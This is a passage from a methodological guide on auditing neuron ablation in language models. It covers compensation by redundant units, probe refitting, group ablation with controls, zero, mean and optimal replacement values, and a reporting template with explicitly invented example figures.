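The type of intervention matters too. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov edited the 768 residual-stream dimensions of a multilingual BERT model. In most of their tests, they could zero about 400 dimensions in layer 2, or 200–300 in layers 7 and 12, without increasing the model's error rate. They then shifted the dimensions towards another class, such as from masculine to feminine, by a multiple of the difference between each dimension's class means. The highest-ranked dimensions were shifted by up to eight times that difference.

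For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 dimensions made the model predict the wrong word 49% of the time. In 37% of all cases, it produced the right word in the wrong gender. Zeroing the same dimensions caused errors only 1% of the time.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the weakness of ablation. A shift of eight times the class difference can be a much larger edit than setting an activation to zero. The word to be predicted was also in the model's input, so the model had plenty of other information it could use to recover the word. Antverg and Belinkov counted only changes in the predicted word, which would miss a fall in its probability from 0.9 to 0.6. An audit should measure the loss or the KL divergence instead. Shifting is a useful second test for neurons whose class means differ, but it would barely change the activation of neuron 7,204.

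Other units can also compensate for a missing one. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, built a 125-million-parameter language model in which some MLP units compute simple logical combinations. One unit distinguished common function words, such as "the", from content words. Removing its contribution changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats. But removing the direction for this distinction from the layer's whole output raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction. Many units contributed to that direction, so the model could do without any one of them. The ratio may overstate the direction's importance, because removing a random direction can have almost no effect on the loss.

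Even removing a direction may leave the information in place. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained small models on tasks such as tracking whether a sequence so far contains an odd number of ones. Jiang removed the direction that a linear probe used to read the answer, then fitted a new probe to the remaining activations. The new probe was as accurate as the old one. In one model, accuracy was 0.987 before the removal and 0.988 after.

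This can happen when a layer stores the answer twice, as with the two units with identical activations in the earlier example. If later layers read the deleted copy, the model's output gets worse even though the other copy is intact. If they read the other copy, the output stays the same even though the model needs the answer. Neither result shows whether the model could perform well without the answer.

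Jiang therefore kept removing probe directions until no linear probe did better than chance, or until 100 directions were gone. On the odd-or-even task and a task of combining permutations, removing one direction had lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set eliminated 78–98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and model type, while removing equally many random directions eliminated at most 3.9%. The models were small, and in many runs a probe still did better than chance after 100 directions were removed. Still, the result shows that the small effect of removing a single direction can be misleading.

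The same check is easy to run in an audit. After ablating a set of neurons, the researcher fits a new probe to the rest of the layer. If the probe still detects French, the ablation hasn't removed the information, so an unchanged output doesn't show that the model doesn't need that information.

### Ablating discarded units in groups

Group ablation can reveal units that replace one another. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes six neurons that help a model predict "an" before a vowel. With all six in place, the KL divergence from the model's original predictions was 0.06. Removing any one of them left it at 0.06–0.07, but removing all six raised it to 4.56. Testing them only individually would have made all six seem unimportant. Some groups do have a neuron that the others can't replace. In a group involved in copying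 text from the prompt, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

A researcher can test the remaining 8,776 discarded neurons with only 88 ablations by dividing them into 88 groups of about 100. If ablating a group has an effect, the researcher can split the group in half and test each half. Kramár and colleagues recommend testing fixed blocks of units in a similar way when there is only one pair of prompts.

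Random grouping would almost never put six interchangeable neurons together. The random subsets behind the bound on missed effects also have this weakness. If each unit is included with a probability of 10%, a subset contains all six only once in a million draws. Grouping neurons by correlated activations or similar outgoing weights is more likely to put interchangeable neurons together. The effects of ablating different groups can also cancel out when the groups are ablated together, so a larger group whose ablation has no effect may still contain units that matter.

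Removing many neurons usually does some damage whatever they represent, so each group needs a control of the same size. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) is a good example. The researchers zeroed 2,672 of the 36,864 MLP neurons in Pythia-160M, chosen because they matched neurons in GPT-2. They then compared the result with zeroing five random sets of other neurons, each with as many neurons from each layer as the matched set. Zeroing the matched neurons did more damage than zeroing the random sets.

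Oskin shows how an ablation without a control can mislead. Removing the logical units from every layer raised the loss by 5.16 nats, more than the roughly 3.5 nats expected from adding up the layers' separate effects. But removing an equal number of ordinary units raised it by 4.63 nats, so most of the increase had little to do with logic.

The same approach can test the screen as a whole. The researcher ablates the 1,024 survivors together, then several random sets of 1,024 discarded neurons. If ablating the discarded sets damages the measured output about as much, the screen has not favoured the neurons that the output depends on.

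### Choosing the replacement value

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish two ways ablation can cause damage. It deletes information about the input, which is the effect an audit should measure. The replacement value can also cause what they call spoofing, where it gives later layers false information, for example by making one text look like another.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on the 10% of tokens that are French and 0 on the rest, and later layers treat any value above 0.5 as a sign of French. Zero ablation gives those layers the wrong signal on 10% of tokens. The neuron's mean is 1, so mean ablation makes the other 90% look French. For the earlier neuron whose activation stays close to 5, mean ablation is much safer.

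Optimal ablation uses the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(f(x; a), f(x))].

Here f(x) is the model's normal output, f(x; a) is its output with the unit fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower average L than the best constant a. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average L can't be lower than that of the best constant in the mixture.

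Li and Janson compared the methods on attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model has to complete "Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage from zero and mean ablation therefore came from spoofing. The proportions could be quite different for single neurons.

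Finding the best constant takes a separate optimisation for each unit, but an audit can skip most of these. Optimal ablation can't do more damage than mean ablation, so the researcher needs the best constant only for units that appear important under mean ablation. This holds only if both methods use the same text and measure damage as the difference from the model's original output.

Optimal ablation replaces a unit's activation with the constant that minimizes the model's loss, so it doesn't show whether the model can run without the unit. A massive activation, for example, could appear harmless to remove, as it does under mean ablation. A researcher who plans to delete units without adding a constant should rely on zero ablation. For SAE latents, ablation rankings can also reflect pairs that cancel each other, so the researcher should apply the corrections for massive activations first.

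### What to report

Readers need to know which neurons could have appeared in the result. The report should therefore state the screen and its threshold, the tokens and positions sampled, and how many units the screen discarded. It should also give the results under at least one other screen and the outcome of the audit. The table shows how this might look for the French example, using invented figures.

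| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Screen | Absolute difference of class means divided by standard deviation, computed on training passages only; top 1,024 kept |
| Text and positions | 3,000 French and 3,000 English passages of news and fiction; activations averaged over all tokens except the start marker |
| Discarded | 8,976 of 10,000 MLP neurons in one layer; all scores and ranks published |
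| Probe | Five neurons; held-out F1 of 0.93 with the screen and 0.93 without it |
| Second screen | Top 1,024 by attribution; 190 neurons in common with the first screen; held-out F1 of 0.89; two of the same five neurons selected |
| Audit settings | Mean ablation on 20,000 tokens of new French text; "important" means raising the loss by at least 0.002 nats, the median for the five selected neurons |
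| Discarded neurons with the highest attributions | 37 of 200 important; the largest effect is 0.031 nats, from neuron 7,204, and 0.028 nats under optimal ablation |
| Random sample of the rest | None of 300 important; about 86 important neurons could remain among 8,776 at 95% confidence |
| Groups | 88 groups with similar outgoing weights; four did more damage than any of 20 random groups of the same size |
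| Refitted probe | F1 of 0.92 on the rest of the layer after ablation of the five selected neurons |
| Conclusion | The five neurons predict French, but the model also depends on neurons that the screen discarded |

A researcher who has not run an audit should report that the discarded neurons are untested. They can accurately claim "we found five neurons that predict French among the 1,024 we kept," but not "the model uses five neurons to represent French."
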